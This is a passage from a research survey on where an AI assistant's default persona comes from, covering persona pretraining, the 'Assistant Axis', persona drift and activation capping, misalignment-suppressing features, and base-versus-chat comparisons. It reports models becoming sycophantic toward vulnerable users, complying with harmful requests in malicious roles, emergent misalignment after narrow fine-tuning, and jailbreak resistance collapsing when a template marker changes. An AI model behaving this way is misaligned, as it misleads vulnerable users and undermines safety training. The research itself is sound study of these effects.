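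Mid-training data that shows assistants at work makes the contribution of assistant training look smaller than it is. Suppose a model answers requests helpfully 5% of the time after pre-training on web text, 40% after mid-training and 95% after post-training. Someone who compares the released base model, which has already been through mid-training, with the chat model will credit assistant training with 55 percentage points, although up to 90 may come from data that shows assistants at work. The same person might also find that training on a thousand responses is enough to make the base model helpful, and credit ordinary web text with preparation that may have happened during mid-training.

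Hewitt and colleagues recognised this problem and chose OLMo 7B as their second model because its developers had not intentionally put any instruction data into its pre-training. It did as well without instructions as Llama 2, for which there is no such assurance. This is the best evidence that plain text is enough. By contrast, An and colleagues used Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral models, whose training data is not public. Vergara-Browne and colleagues avoided the mid-training stage by using the last checkpoint before it, and the earliest persona vectors appeared well before that stage.

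Even when developers deliberately leave out instruction data, the corpus still contains examples of assistants, because people have posted many chatbot conversations online since 2022 and web crawls collect them. Marks and colleagues suggest that each generation of assistants helps define the character that the next generation writes as. If so, a base model from 2026 may have learned its idea of an assistant largely from earlier chatbots, whereas a base model from 2020 had to assemble one from human experts, fictional robots and customer service staff. The persona selection model can be true of both, but "already in the pre-training data" means something different for each.

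### Setting the persona from the start

A more direct test is to change what a model learns about the assistant in pre-training and keep post-training the same. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) did this in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* with models of up to 3 billion parameters. They wrote a constitution stating the values they wanted the assistant to have, and another model wrote short first-person comments on web documents in line with it. They inserted these comments into about 10% of the documents, each after a special marker for the assistant. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added only about 0.55% to the training text.

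The main comparison is between models trained on the comments from the start of pre-training, models trained on them only in a final mid-training stage, and models never trained on them. The first two groups trained on the same comments. All three groups then had the same fine-tuning on 300,000 single-turn conversations, whose replies expressed the same values.

One test consisted of moral dilemmas that the training data did not cover. For example, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must report them or hide them so that patients can keep taking it. Starting early made a clear difference, but only in the larger models:

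| Reduction in risky choices from early comments | 1.7B model, 100 billion tokens | 3B model, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with comments in mid-training only | About 4 points | About 19 points |
| Compared with no comments | About 2 points | About 18 points |

The models given comments early valued truthfulness and justice most, while the others favoured learning and creativity. But models given comments only in mid-training resisted jailbreaks at least as well as those given them early.

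Post-training still had to attach the persona to the assistant, a step that Minder and colleagues call persona binding. When they fine-tuned on the same prompts with the datasets' original replies, which did not express the persona, the models with early comments lost most of their advantage on the dilemmas. The team also traced particular values back to pre-training. They removed every fine-tuning example that cited a given article of the constitution, then asked the models questions that called for that article. The models with early comments still cited the missing article at 21% of the normal rate, while the models without comments never cited it.

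The team also tested whether these effects depended on the chat template. They call this test template removal, though they actually replaced the special assistant marker with the ordinary word "assistant" at test time. Jailbreak resistance collapsed in every model, including those with early comments. The models' values hardly changed, and the models with early comments kept their lead. So the refusals depended heavily on a familiar marker, unlike the value judgments. This test is narrower than running the models on plain text, because the conversation still had a recognisable format.

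Further training on chemistry texts weakened the values of all the models, but the early models' values again remained stronger than the others'. The success rates of one set of direct jailbreak requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rates back to about 2%.

Minder and colleagues interpret their results as support for the persona selection model, and conclude that post-training can select a persona but cannot add values missing from pre-training. Their experiments are better evidence that pre-training matters than that post-training cannot add values. They used only supervised fine-tuning for post-training, and even this method quickly shifted default opinions in experiments by Dierking and colleagues. The models were also small and often hedged or refused when writing freely, so the team inferred their values from the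 probabilities of fixed answer options. None of the tests measured whether the models were helpful by default.

Reinforcement learning is the most important omission, because the rival account depends on it. Minder and colleagues note that some laboratories already use about as much computation for it as for pre-training, and that it can weaken values a model learned earlier. They have not yet tested whether a persona from pre-training would persist through reinforcement learning.

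## How the default is represented inside the model

If post-training makes one character the usual speaker, the network's internal state should differ when it writes as another character. Researchers can look for that difference directly in models with open weights.

### Activations, directions and steering

As a network processes text, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. These numbers are the activations. Unlike the weights, they change with the text. A direction v is another list of the same length, scaled so that its own length is one. The projection of an activation h onto v measures how much of that direction h contains:

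⟨h, v⟩ = h_1 v_1 + h_2 v_2 + … + h_n v_n

If each token had only two numbers, with h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the projection of h onto v would be 2.6. Steering adds a multiple of v to h. Adding 2v gives (4.2, 2.6), which raises the projection to 4.6 and leaves the part of h at right angles to v unchanged. The later layers then work from the altered numbers. If the text changes as expected, the direction affects the behaviour and isn't just correlated with it.

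Cosine similarity compares two directions, from 1 (the same) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite).

### Placing the Assistant among other characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used these tools to locate the assistant persona among the other characters a model can play. They studied the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with Qwen's written-out reasoning switched off.

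The researchers began with 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to oracle and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. Under every prompt, the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, giving 1,200 responses per role. A judge model sorted the responses into those that fully played the role, those that partially played it, with the model still calling itself an AI, and those that didn't play it. For each role, the researchers then averaged the activations at a middle layer over all response tokens, separately for full and partial role-play. Each average is a role vector, and each model yielded between 377 and 463 of them.

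The "default" responses came from asking the model the same questions once with no system prompt and once with each of four prompts that told it to behave normally, such as "Respond as yourself". Most of these responses therefore followed a system prompt, though a nearly neutral one.

Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which the role vectors differ most, followed by the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Between 4 and 19 of these components accounted for 70% of the variation among roles, which is few given that each vector contains several thousand numbers. But the 70% covers only differences between characters. In almost 19,000 ordinary assistant responses, the same components accounted for 19% to 34% of all variation in the activations. The rest probably reflects the responses' topics and sentence structure.

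The first component had evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. It was nearly the same in all three models, and the roles' positions on it correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. Later components were less similar across models. On the second, Qwen and Llama correlated at 0.89, but Gemma did not closely resemble either.

Lu and colleagues then placed the default Assistant on each of the top ten components, using a scale from 0 to 1 set by the two most extreme roles. The Assistant was extreme only on the first component, where it was 0.03 from one end. It was fairly ordinary on the other nine, between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end.

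That result depends partly on the list of roles. A list with no ghosts or oracles might have produced a different first component, and the researchers acknowledge their list is probably incomplete. But they repeated the analysis with 240 character traits instead of roles and found a similar first component, which ran from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter.

They defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as a difference between two averages:

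a = average activation (default Assistant) − average of the role vectors (full role-play only)

At the middle layer, the Assistant axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in every model. The researchers recommend this definition of the axis for other models because their first component may represent something else. In Qwen, the traits closest to the Assistant end include transparent, grounded and flexible, and those at the opposite end include enigmatic, subversive and dramatic.

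The default character also differs between models. The traits most similar to the default were calm and methodical in Gemma, pensive and educational in Qwen, and strategic, patient and diplomatic in Llama.

Researchers can also contrast the Assistant with the user. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) examines models that play human users but tend to sound like assistants. Directions for 20 assistant-like traits, including "helpful", pointed away from the direction for the user's role. Steering along the user's direction made the simulated users leave the conversation 67% of the time, up from 48%.

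### What steering does to role-play

To test what the axis does, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the Assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger. Without steering, a model given one of these roles usually does the job but still calls itself a language model. The researchers steered the model away from the Assistant while asking questions such as "Who are you?", and used another model to classify who seemed to be speaking.

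When steered, all three models took on new identities more often. Asked its name while playing a debugger, unsteered Qwen gave its real name and developer. With some steering, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With more, it said it was a coder called C-17 who prayed to the god of the code. Qwen was the most likely to claim to be human, while Gemma took on nonhuman identities more often than human ones. Llama took on new identities most often, split evenly between human and nonhuman. Under extreme steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose whatever role they were given.

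Steering towards the Assistant had a milder effect than ending the role-play. When system prompts assigned malicious characters, steering sharply reduced harmful answers but only slightly increased refusals. More often, the model engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, when Llama was asked in the role of an extremist how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment, it suggested boycotting them and reporting them to regulators.

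These tests show that the axis affects which character speaks and how safely it behaves. They are weaker evidence about helpfulness. A model steered away from the Assistant might still fix a script or answer a factual question well, but nobody measured this.

### The same direction in base models

Lu and colleagues ran two tests of whether the axis exists before post-training. In the simpler one, they had the base version of Gemma 2 27B read responses written by the post-trained version, then repeated the component analysis on the base model's activations. The components were nearly identical to the post-trained model's. The base model therefore distinguishes these characters when it reads an assistant model's text, but the result doesn't show which characters it would write unprompted.

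For the other test, the researchers computed the axis in the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then used it to steer the corresponding base models as they continued openings such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as". They used Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 3.3 because it had a base version available. For each opening and steering strength, they collected 400 continuations and had a judge model label them.

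Steering towards the Assistant produced more human speakers in helping roles, such as therapists, consultants and coaches, and fewer speakers with a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Other changes differed between the models. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and less curious.

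After pre-training, then, this direction already meant something close to "helpful professional", and it became associated with being an AI later. This fits the persona selection model, as does the transfer in the other direction, from Olmo 3's early checkpoints to the finished assistant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also computed the direction for evil separately from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. Each version made the base model more evil in the other two formats too, although the dialogue version's effect on stories was not statistically significant. A base model's knowledge of a character trait is apparently not tied to conversations.

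The researchers had to steer the base models towards this character, and openings such as "My job is to" already suggest a speaker with an occupation, so the test does not show that an unsteered base model tends towards it. Post-training may also have added something the test did not detect, because the axis came from the post-trained models and a base model may respond only to the part of it that it already represents. Conversations with earlier chatbots in the pre-training data may also have contributed to what the axis represents.

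### Conversations that move a model off its default

Researchers can also use the axis to follow a model through a conversation. Lu and colleagues had three other models play users in four kinds of conversation: help with coding, help with writing, emotional support and philosophical discussion of AI. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each combination of model, simulated user and kind of conversation. The models under study had no system prompt. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each reply and projected the average onto the axis.

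The models drifted slightly during coding and writing but stayed within the Assistant's usual range, while in emotional and philosophical conversations they moved well away from it. This happened in all three models and with all three simulated users, none of whom were told to break the persona.

Individual messages showed much the same pattern. The model stayed near its default when users asked technical or practical how-to questions, or requested a checklist or edits to a draft. It moved away when users disclosed emotional distress, pressed it to reflect on its own workings or demanded to know what its experience was like. Requests for a particular literary voice also moved it away, so a writing task may shift the model if it asks for a rougher, more ironic narrator rather than a tighter paragraph.

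A reply's position on the axis depended more on the user's latest message than on the starting point. A statistical model using only the content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply moved from the previous one. Drift during a conversation may therefore come partly from a series of messages that are each best answered by a different speaker, rather than from a gradual loss of the persona.

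Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training steers models towards the Assistant's region but "only loosely tethers them to it". A model usually starts there, but it can drift away during an ordinary conversation and return after ordinary requests. In one test, Qwen began in an unethical role, and its activations returned to the Assistant's range after the user asked for several explanations and how-to guides. It had complied with earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next one in half of the reruns.

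A model can move far from the Assistant without becoming harmful. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from it, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Across roles, the position of one reply correlated only moderately with the harmfulness of the next (0.39 to 0.52), but replies near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful ones. In the researchers' worst examples, the models were too accommodating. Qwen told a user with growing delusions that they were "touching the edges of something real", and promised a lonely user that it would always be there. The models were still responding to what these users seemed to want, but without the judgement that makes such responses helpful.

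To test whether the position itself mattered, Lu and colleagues replayed conversations with a floor under the projection, a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis and τ is the floor. If the projection is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ; otherwise, nothing changes. With τ = 3, the earlier example's projection of 2.6 would rise by 0.4. The team applied this cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with τ near the default Assistant's typical value. With this cap, Qwen hedged its claims about consciousness and suggested other sources of support to the lonely user. On prompts that assigned malicious characters, capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The drift therefore contributed to the bad replies,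 at least in these two models.

The drift study used only simulated users, and its coding conversations were short by the standards of agent work. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations, including closed models from Anthropic, in long coding sessions with an agent harness. Some drifted almost immediately, others drifted after tens of steps, and one barely drifted over as many as 1,500 steps. The changes mostly affected the models' tone and how they described themselves. Compressing the earlier conversation did not reliably undo these changes, but inserting one exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored the intended manner. So coding seems to keep a model near its default for a dozen turns, but not necessarily throughout a long agent session.

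### Does one axis fit every language?

Lu and colleagues doubt that a straight line fully captures the Assistant, and they studied it only in English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed a separate axis for Qwen 3 32B in each of 31 languages, using translated versions of 30 roles and 50 questions. They took the default only from responses without a system prompt, but their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 to the one Lu and colleagues published, so the nearly neutral prompts in the original study made little difference.

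Across the other languages, the axis had an average similarity of 0.743 to the English one, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Noise explains only part of these differences, since the axes from two separate runs had a similarity of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. Languages with more text on the web generally had axes closer to the English one, and their default responses were nearer its Assistant end. Chinese was an exception. Its axis had a similarity of only 0.621 to the English one, even though the default and role-playing states were further apart in Chinese than in any other language.

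Yoo and colleagues conclude that the model has no single representation of the Assistant for all languages, but the axes for different languages have much in common. When the team broke each axis down into directions associated with individual words, the top word was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 languages. In a test with nine languages, strong steering towards the Assistant reduced harmful answers by a similar amount with the English axis as with the language's own.

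The cause of the differences is unclear. The training text may describe assistants differently in each language, or the model may have had less post-training in some languages. The training data that could settle this is not public. Some of the differences could also come from how they were measured. Qwen fully played the assigned role in 82% of responses in the languages with the most web text but only 38% in those with the least, and nobody checked the machine translations by hand.

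Persona space may be curved, even within one language. *PersonaManifold* (2026) treats it as a curved surface and steers along the curve instead of in a straight line. Its analysis of about 2,000 personas kept 200 to 500 dimensions to retain 99% of the variation. The 4 to 19 components in the Assistant Axis study covered only 70%, so the two results are consistent, but a few directions leave out much of the detail.

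### The Assistant in smaller parts

Averages can hide parts that always occur together. A sparse autoencoder looks for such parts without requiring researchers to choose two groups to compare. It is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions d_i and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

h ≈ b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_m d_m

The term b is a constant, and training keeps most of the strengths f_i at zero for any given token. Each dictionary entry, together with its strength, is a feature. Researchers find out what a feature represents by reading the text that activates it most, and they find out what it does by steering the model with its direction.

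OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) applied this method to the closed model GPT-4o, using an autoencoder with about two million features that was trained on the base version. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about a narrow subject, which made it malicious on unrelated subjects too. They examined the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen the most, then steered the misaligned models with each one to see which restored normal behaviour.

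Of the ten most effective features, two were active where answers begin in question-and-answer text, and five on explanations or different kinds of advice. The other three were active on sad news, official quotations and formal documents, so not all ten are clearly about helpfulness. The strongest feature brought misalignment below 1% in every model without making the text incoherent. In web text, it was most active on instructional writing. In chats, it was most active on the last token of the marker that opens the assistant's message, where it was also more active than any other feature. Strengthening it made the model give clear, practical advice, while weakening it made the answers whimsical and abstract.

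OpenAI calls this the "assistant persona" feature. It resembles the Assistant Axis in that it can restore the default, its opposite is a theatrical or whimsical manner, and its dictionary comes from a base model. But it ranked only ninth among the features that were more active when GPT-4o answered as the assistant than when it answered as the user, so several other features evidently help distinguish the two speakers. Weakening the restorative features also had limited success in making the original model malicious, so losing any one of them isn't enough to replace the Assistant with a bad character.

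In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model, and checked their main findings on Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the model's ordinary replies, its replies in one of four roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy), and its stories about other characters. After removing features that were rare, equally active everywhere or dependent on the prompt's wording, they steered the model with the rest at an early, a middle and a late layer.

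Only 8, 5 and 2 features at those layers made the output more like the Assistant, and they did so in different ways:

| What the feature adds | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Assistant itself, commenting on the task or role | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| An Assistant habit, such as offering help or comforting the user | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| An AI identity, such as being a language model from Google | 3 | 1 | 1 |

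One early-layer feature made characters ask repeatedly whether they could help, and a middle-layer feature made them assure the user that they were available. A character could acquire either habit and keep its own identity, which is some of the most direct evidence that a model represents offering help separately from being an AI. Random directions of similar strength produced none of the effects in the table, so those effects don't come simply from disturbing the network.

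The model also kept much of the Assistant's behavior when it played a role. On average, the habit features were active in 82% of ordinary replies and 57% of replies in a role, but in at most 2% of stories, where the characters have no user to help. One of these features, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of replies from every speaker, including Poppy the dog. So even when the model plays a dog, it still responds to the user much as the Assistant would.

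Danilov and colleagues found that roles differed from the default mainly in a group of features they call Immersive Simulation Mode. The model writes as the character when these features are active, but when the researchers suppressed them, it wrote like an assistant describing or performing the character. One of the features was active in 8% of ordinary replies and at least 91% of replies in each role. This part of their account agrees best with the idea of a single axis, and steering with such features moved Gemma along an assistant-to-role direction built in much the same way as Lu's.

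The mode also appeared without any request for role-play, most often when users expressed stress (23% of replies, for one of the features) or anger (16%). In a small test with 12 emotional conversations, Gemma entered the mode immediately, while Llama reached the level typical of role-play by the fourth turn. Neither model entered it in 12 neutral conversations. Emotional conversations therefore produce drift whether researchers measure it with an axis or with features.

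The two methods give different pictures of what remains of the default when the model plays a role, because of how they are calculated. The Assistant Axis is the default minus the average role, so anything they share cancels out. If a model is equally inclined to comfort the user as itself and as Poppy, that inclination adds nothing to the axis, even if it is important to the default. The axis is a good measure of whether the model is speaking as the Assistant, but it can miss help the model gives while playing another character. The feature study has a similar gap because its filters discarded features that were equally active in replies, roles and stories, which may include those that let the model follow a request at all.

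Its evidence is also narrower because the conversations were synthetic, in English and deliberately emotional, so comforting may look more central to the Assistant than it would in coding questions. Gemma wrote only 50 tokens per reply, and a judge model helped label the features. The counts in the table would probably change with another autoencoder or other thresholds. Still, Llama showed the same division between AI identity and Assistant habits, and the roles it played retained both.

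## Tests that separate the weights from the prompt

Researchers can change the weights and the text around the user's message separately to measure how much each contributes to an ordinary reply. Steering shows what a direction inside the model can do, but it doesn't measure these contributions.

### The two-by-two design

The basic experiment needs a base model, its post-trained version and a set of user messages. Each model reads every message twice, once as plain text and once in the post-trained model's chat template, and judges count the helpful replies. Suppose messages like the one about line 12 gave these (invented) rates:

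| | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Post-trained weights | 0.60 | 0.90 |

People normally meet the base model as plain text and the post-trained model in its template. Comparing only those two conditions gives a gap of 0.70, which the other two conditions split into three parts:

- The weight effect is the gain from changing the weights and keeping plain text: 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40.
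- The template effect is the gain from adding the template to the base model: 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15.
- The interaction is whatever those two gains leave unexplained: 0.90 − 0.60 − 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.15.

If the effects of the new weights and the template just added together, the post-trained model would reach 0.75 in its template. It reaches 0.90, as one would expect if post-training had taught it what the template's markers mean. The extra 0.15 requires both the new weights and the template.

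These figures are measured from the base model in plain text. When both models use the template, the post-trained weights add 0.55 instead of 0.40. For the post-trained model, the template adds 0.30 instead of 0.15. Both comparisons of the weights show a trained-in default, but its size depends on the format, so a study that reports one number for "the effect of the weights" should say which format it used.

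Interactions are also harder to measure than individual effects. With 100 independent replies in each condition, the weight effect of 0.40 has a standard error of about 0.06. The interaction combines the errors of all four rates, so its 95% interval is wider, from about −0.02 to 0.32. With 400 replies per condition, the interval narrows to between 0.07 and 0.23.

Rates near 1 can hide an interaction or even reverse its sign. If the post-trained model already gave helpful replies 95% of the time in plain text, the template could add at most 0.05. The interaction would be −0.10 or lower, even if the model had learned its markers perfectly.

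### What can look like an effect of the template

The arithmetic assumes that the two formats differ only in their markup, but some templates insert a system prompt when the conversation has none. The template that Alibaba publishes with its Qwen2.5 instruct models inserts one saying that the model is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud, and that it is a helpful assistant. If a researcher sends only a user message through this template to see how the model behaves without instructions, the model still receives that system prompt.

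Researchers can isolate the effect of that sentence by adding a third format that uses the same template with an explicitly empty system message, which stops the Qwen2.5 template from inserting its own. Suppose the post-trained model in the example gave helpful replies at a rate of 0.90 with the inserted sentence and 0.75 with the empty message. The inserted sentence would then account for half of the template's 0.30 effect, and that half would be ordinary prompt-induced behaviour. An empty system message might itself be unusual for the model, so researchers can also test a neutral one, such as the date. They can catch most problems of this kind by printing the complete string and reading it before they run the model.

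Base models are also hard to test because they often write text that nobody can score. Researchers may therefore add a few-shot scaffold, a set of sample exchanges that shows the kind of output they want. But sample answers to questions also show a helpful assistant, as the fourteen conversations of 2021 did. Suppose only the base model received such a scaffold, and its plain-text rate rose from 0.20 to 0.50 as a result. The apparent weight effect would then fall from 0.40 to 0.10. Giving every condition the same scaffold makes the comparison fairer, but the experiment may then measure how well models imitate the samples.

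In agent tests, the harness adds its own instructions. Song and colleagues used the same instructions for every model, so their runs don't show what a model would do without them. A complete experiment would vary the weights, the template and the harness instructions independently, with two settings for each and eight conditions in total, but base models struggle to operate a harness.

Even a perfectly controlled comparison measures only what changed after the base checkpoint, which may already reflect training on assistant conversations.

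### When weights and template have opposite effects

Maczan's study of disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" includes every condition except base models in the template. The 17-percentage-point increase that came with the template therefore combines the template's own effect with any interaction between template and model type. There would be no interaction if base models had risen from 12% to 29% in the template, while all 17 points would be interaction if they had stayed at 12%.

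In the same study, Maczan also counted claims of inner experience, such as "I feel" or "I wonder". They appeared in 5.5% of the base models' responses, 15% of the post-trained models' responses in plain text and 1% of their responses in the chat template. The new weights nearly tripled the rate of these claims, and the template almost eliminated them. Without the plain-text test, the results would suggest that post-training makes such claims rarer.

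The split also depends on what the prompt asks. A judge model rated from 0 to 2 how strongly each response referred to the model itself:

| Prompt | Base, plain | Post-trained, plain | Post-trained, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the model | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.90 |
| Leaves the model free to write anything | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Asks a factual question | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The weights and the template contributed similar amounts when a prompt asked about the model. But when the model could write about anything, the post-trained weights alone did little to make it mention itself, and almost all the increase came with the template. So no single percentage can describe how much of a model's behaviour comes from its weights.

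Three of Maczan's eight pairs are Qwen 2.5 models, so an inserted system prompt might account for some of the template's effect, but it can't account for all of it. Gemma 2's template has no slot for a system message, yet using the template raised Gemma 2 9B's disclaimer rate from 52% to 75%. Qwen 2.5 7B's rate rose less, from 28% to 40%.

The template probably works at least partly through the disclaimer direction. Adding that direction could make up for a missing template, and subtracting it with the template in place lowered the disclaimer rate in all three models that Maczan steered. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the rate fell from 52% to 25%.

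The close match between steering and the template's disclaimer rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because Maczan chose the steering strength to get a large effect while keeping broken text below 1% of responses. At half that strength, steering barely changed the disclaimer rate, and at one and a half times that strength, 15% of responses were broken.

### Predicting what people will do

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) includes all four conditions and covers 120 pairs of open-weight models from 23 families. The models read the record of a game and predicted a human player's next choice, such as whether to accept an offer. This task didn't involve helping anyone. The 10,050 choices came from bargaining, price negotiation, a game in which a seller tries to persuade a buyer, and two games that each player repeated for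 ten rounds.

Each prompt ended partway through a line of structured data, just before the word for the decision. The researchers read off the model's probability for each possible word. In the bargaining game, for example, they calculated

p = P("accept") / (P("accept") + P("reject"))

This scaffold doesn't suggest an assistant, and it makes even a base model's output easy to score. With a looser ending such as "Answer:", the share of probability that base models put on decision words fell from about 90% to under 10%.

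The model whose predictions correlated better with the human choices won the comparison:

| Format | Base-model wins for each post-trained win |
|---|---|
| Base in plain text, post-trained in its template | 9.7 |
| Both in plain text | 5.0 |
| Both in the template | 5.3 |

Base models predicted people better even when both models read the same text, so the difference must come from the weights. The difference was about the same size in both formats, so there is little sign that the weights and the format interact.

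The higher ratio in the top row suggests that the formats also contributed. But win ratios can't be divided into separate contributions as rates can, because a pair counts as one win whether its correlations differ by 0.01 or by 0.40. The researchers also excluded pairs in which either model assigned too little probability to the decision words, so the three rows may not cover the same pairs. Some differences were large: in the bargaining game, for example, with each model in its usual format, the correlation with human choices was 0.45 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and −0.03 for the post-trained version.

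Post-training made the models better at predicting people in some settings and worse in others. The post-trained models won 57 to 14 on games with a single round, and 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries. In bargaining, they won the opening round 61 to 32, but lost 82 to 4 from the second round onwards. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training shifts a model's predictions towards how people ought to choose, which works for simple decisions but fails once players start to reward and punish one another for earlier moves.

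Changing the prompt barely changed the results. In bargaining and negotiation, base models won 101 of 106 comparisons with the standard prompt and 100 of 106 when the prompt described a player seeking personal gain. The study's significance tests probably overstate the certainty of the result because they treat the pairs as independent, even though Qwen models make up 32 of the 120 pairs and some post-trained models appear twice with different base models. But base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest model families, so the result doesn't depend on Qwen.

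*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained models on a much wider range of behaviour. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. In one experiment, people pressed one key if a word such as "seaplane" existed in English and another if it didn't. The researchers measured how much probability each model gave to the participant's actual response.

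The base model did better in almost every comparison across the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, and the researchers report that this held with different prompt formats. The differences were small. Instruction-tuned models were worse by an average of 0.11 standard deviations and reasoning models by 0.14, while psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect. Because the pattern appeared in so many comparisons, a quirk of one task or template is unlikely to explain it.

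This seems to conflict with the post-trained models' success on lotteries and single-round games. One possible reason is that Psych-201 transcripts cover whole experimental sessions, so a participant's earlier responses usually precede the one the model has to predict. Base models also did better in the games once there was a history.

Overconfidence doesn't fully explain the gap. Post-trained models may be too sure of the most likely response, while people's responses vary, so Binz and colleagues looked only at whether each model's top prediction was right. Overconfidence alone wouldn't lower a model's score on this measure, but post-trained models still did worse.

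Adding information to the prompt had less effect than changing the weights. Facts about the participant, such as age, nationality and education, changed predictions of that person's responses by no more than 0.02 standard deviations in either direction.

Further training can make a model more or less human-like, depending on what developers train for. Centaur, which researchers fine-tuned on an earlier part of the same dataset, predicted people's behavior on unseen tasks better than it did before fine-tuning, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. Training a model to be an assistant apparently makes it less human-like, and this effect has grown from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

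### Changing the weights by degrees

A comparison of two finished models gives only two points. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, filled in the points between them by mixing the weights:

θ(α) = θ_base + α(θ_tuned − θ_base)

One test multiplies the weight changes made by tuning by a factor α, then adds them to the base model's weights. Setting α to 0 gives the base model, and setting it to 1 gives the tuned model. At α = 0.5, every weight is halfway between its base and tuned values, and at α = 1.25, every change is 25% larger than in the tuned model. The prompt stays the same throughout, so any change in behaviour must come from the weights.

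The behaviour in question was random choice. A prompt might ask the model to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and the researchers would run it 200 times. They measured the error as total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ_i |p_i − q_i|

Here p_i is the share of answers that the prompt asks for and q_i the share that the model gives. A model that always answered A would have an error of ½(0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30. The table shows the average error over five such tasks:

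| α | OLMo 2, base to fine-tuned | Qwen 2.5, base to instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.198 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.459 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.519 |

The models became worse at random choice as α increased, even beyond the released weights. The probability of the most likely answer also rose, from 0.40 to 0.55 in OLMo 2 and from 0.59 to 0.95 in Qwen 2.5.

The error also rose across the public OLMo 2 checkpoints, from 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Extra training alone doesn't explain the increase. A version of Qwen 2.5 with much more next-token training, mainly for coding, had an error of 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the ordinary base model and 0.540 for the instruct version.

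Nobody trained the mixed-weight models, so their behaviour may not match any real stage of post-training. The base models were also poor at the task. One instruct model, Llama 3.1 8B, beat its base version on the 70/30 choice but did worse on average. With a single prompt format, the method also can't detect a template effect or an interaction.

Post-training may change what a model does by default while leaving its knowledge intact. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a closed model, had an average error of 0.52 when it made one choice per call, but only 0.03 when it wrote out the probabilities. Training for helpfulness might encourage a model to settle on one answer, since people usually want the best answer, not a random draw from the plausible ones. Jang and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

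The same method would work well for testing helpfulness. Researchers could give each mixture the message about line 12 and count the proposed fixes. If fixes became common at α = 0.25, that would support the view that a base model needs only a small push to answer.

### Does the default stay in the assistant's turn?

If the Assistant is a character that the network writes only in the assistant's turn, its preferences shouldn't affect the network's predictions of the user's messages. Fine-tuning normally ignores these predictions, so it doesn't directly train them. But in the coin-flip test that Marks and colleagues cite, the closed model Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually completed the user's message with the side of the coin that led to the harmless task.

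Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated this test on open-weight models. Nguyen paired each of ten harmless tasks with each of ten harmful ones and wrote four versions of each pair, swapping the order of the tasks and which side of the coin led to which task. This cancels out any tendency to favor the word "heads" or the first task. The bias is the probability of the side that leads to the harmless task minus the probability of the other side, averaged over all 400 messages, so a fair coin gives zero.

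| Post-trained model | Bias | Probability of the harmless task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.078 | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.235 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.257 | 63% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.577 | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.584 | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.662 | 83% |

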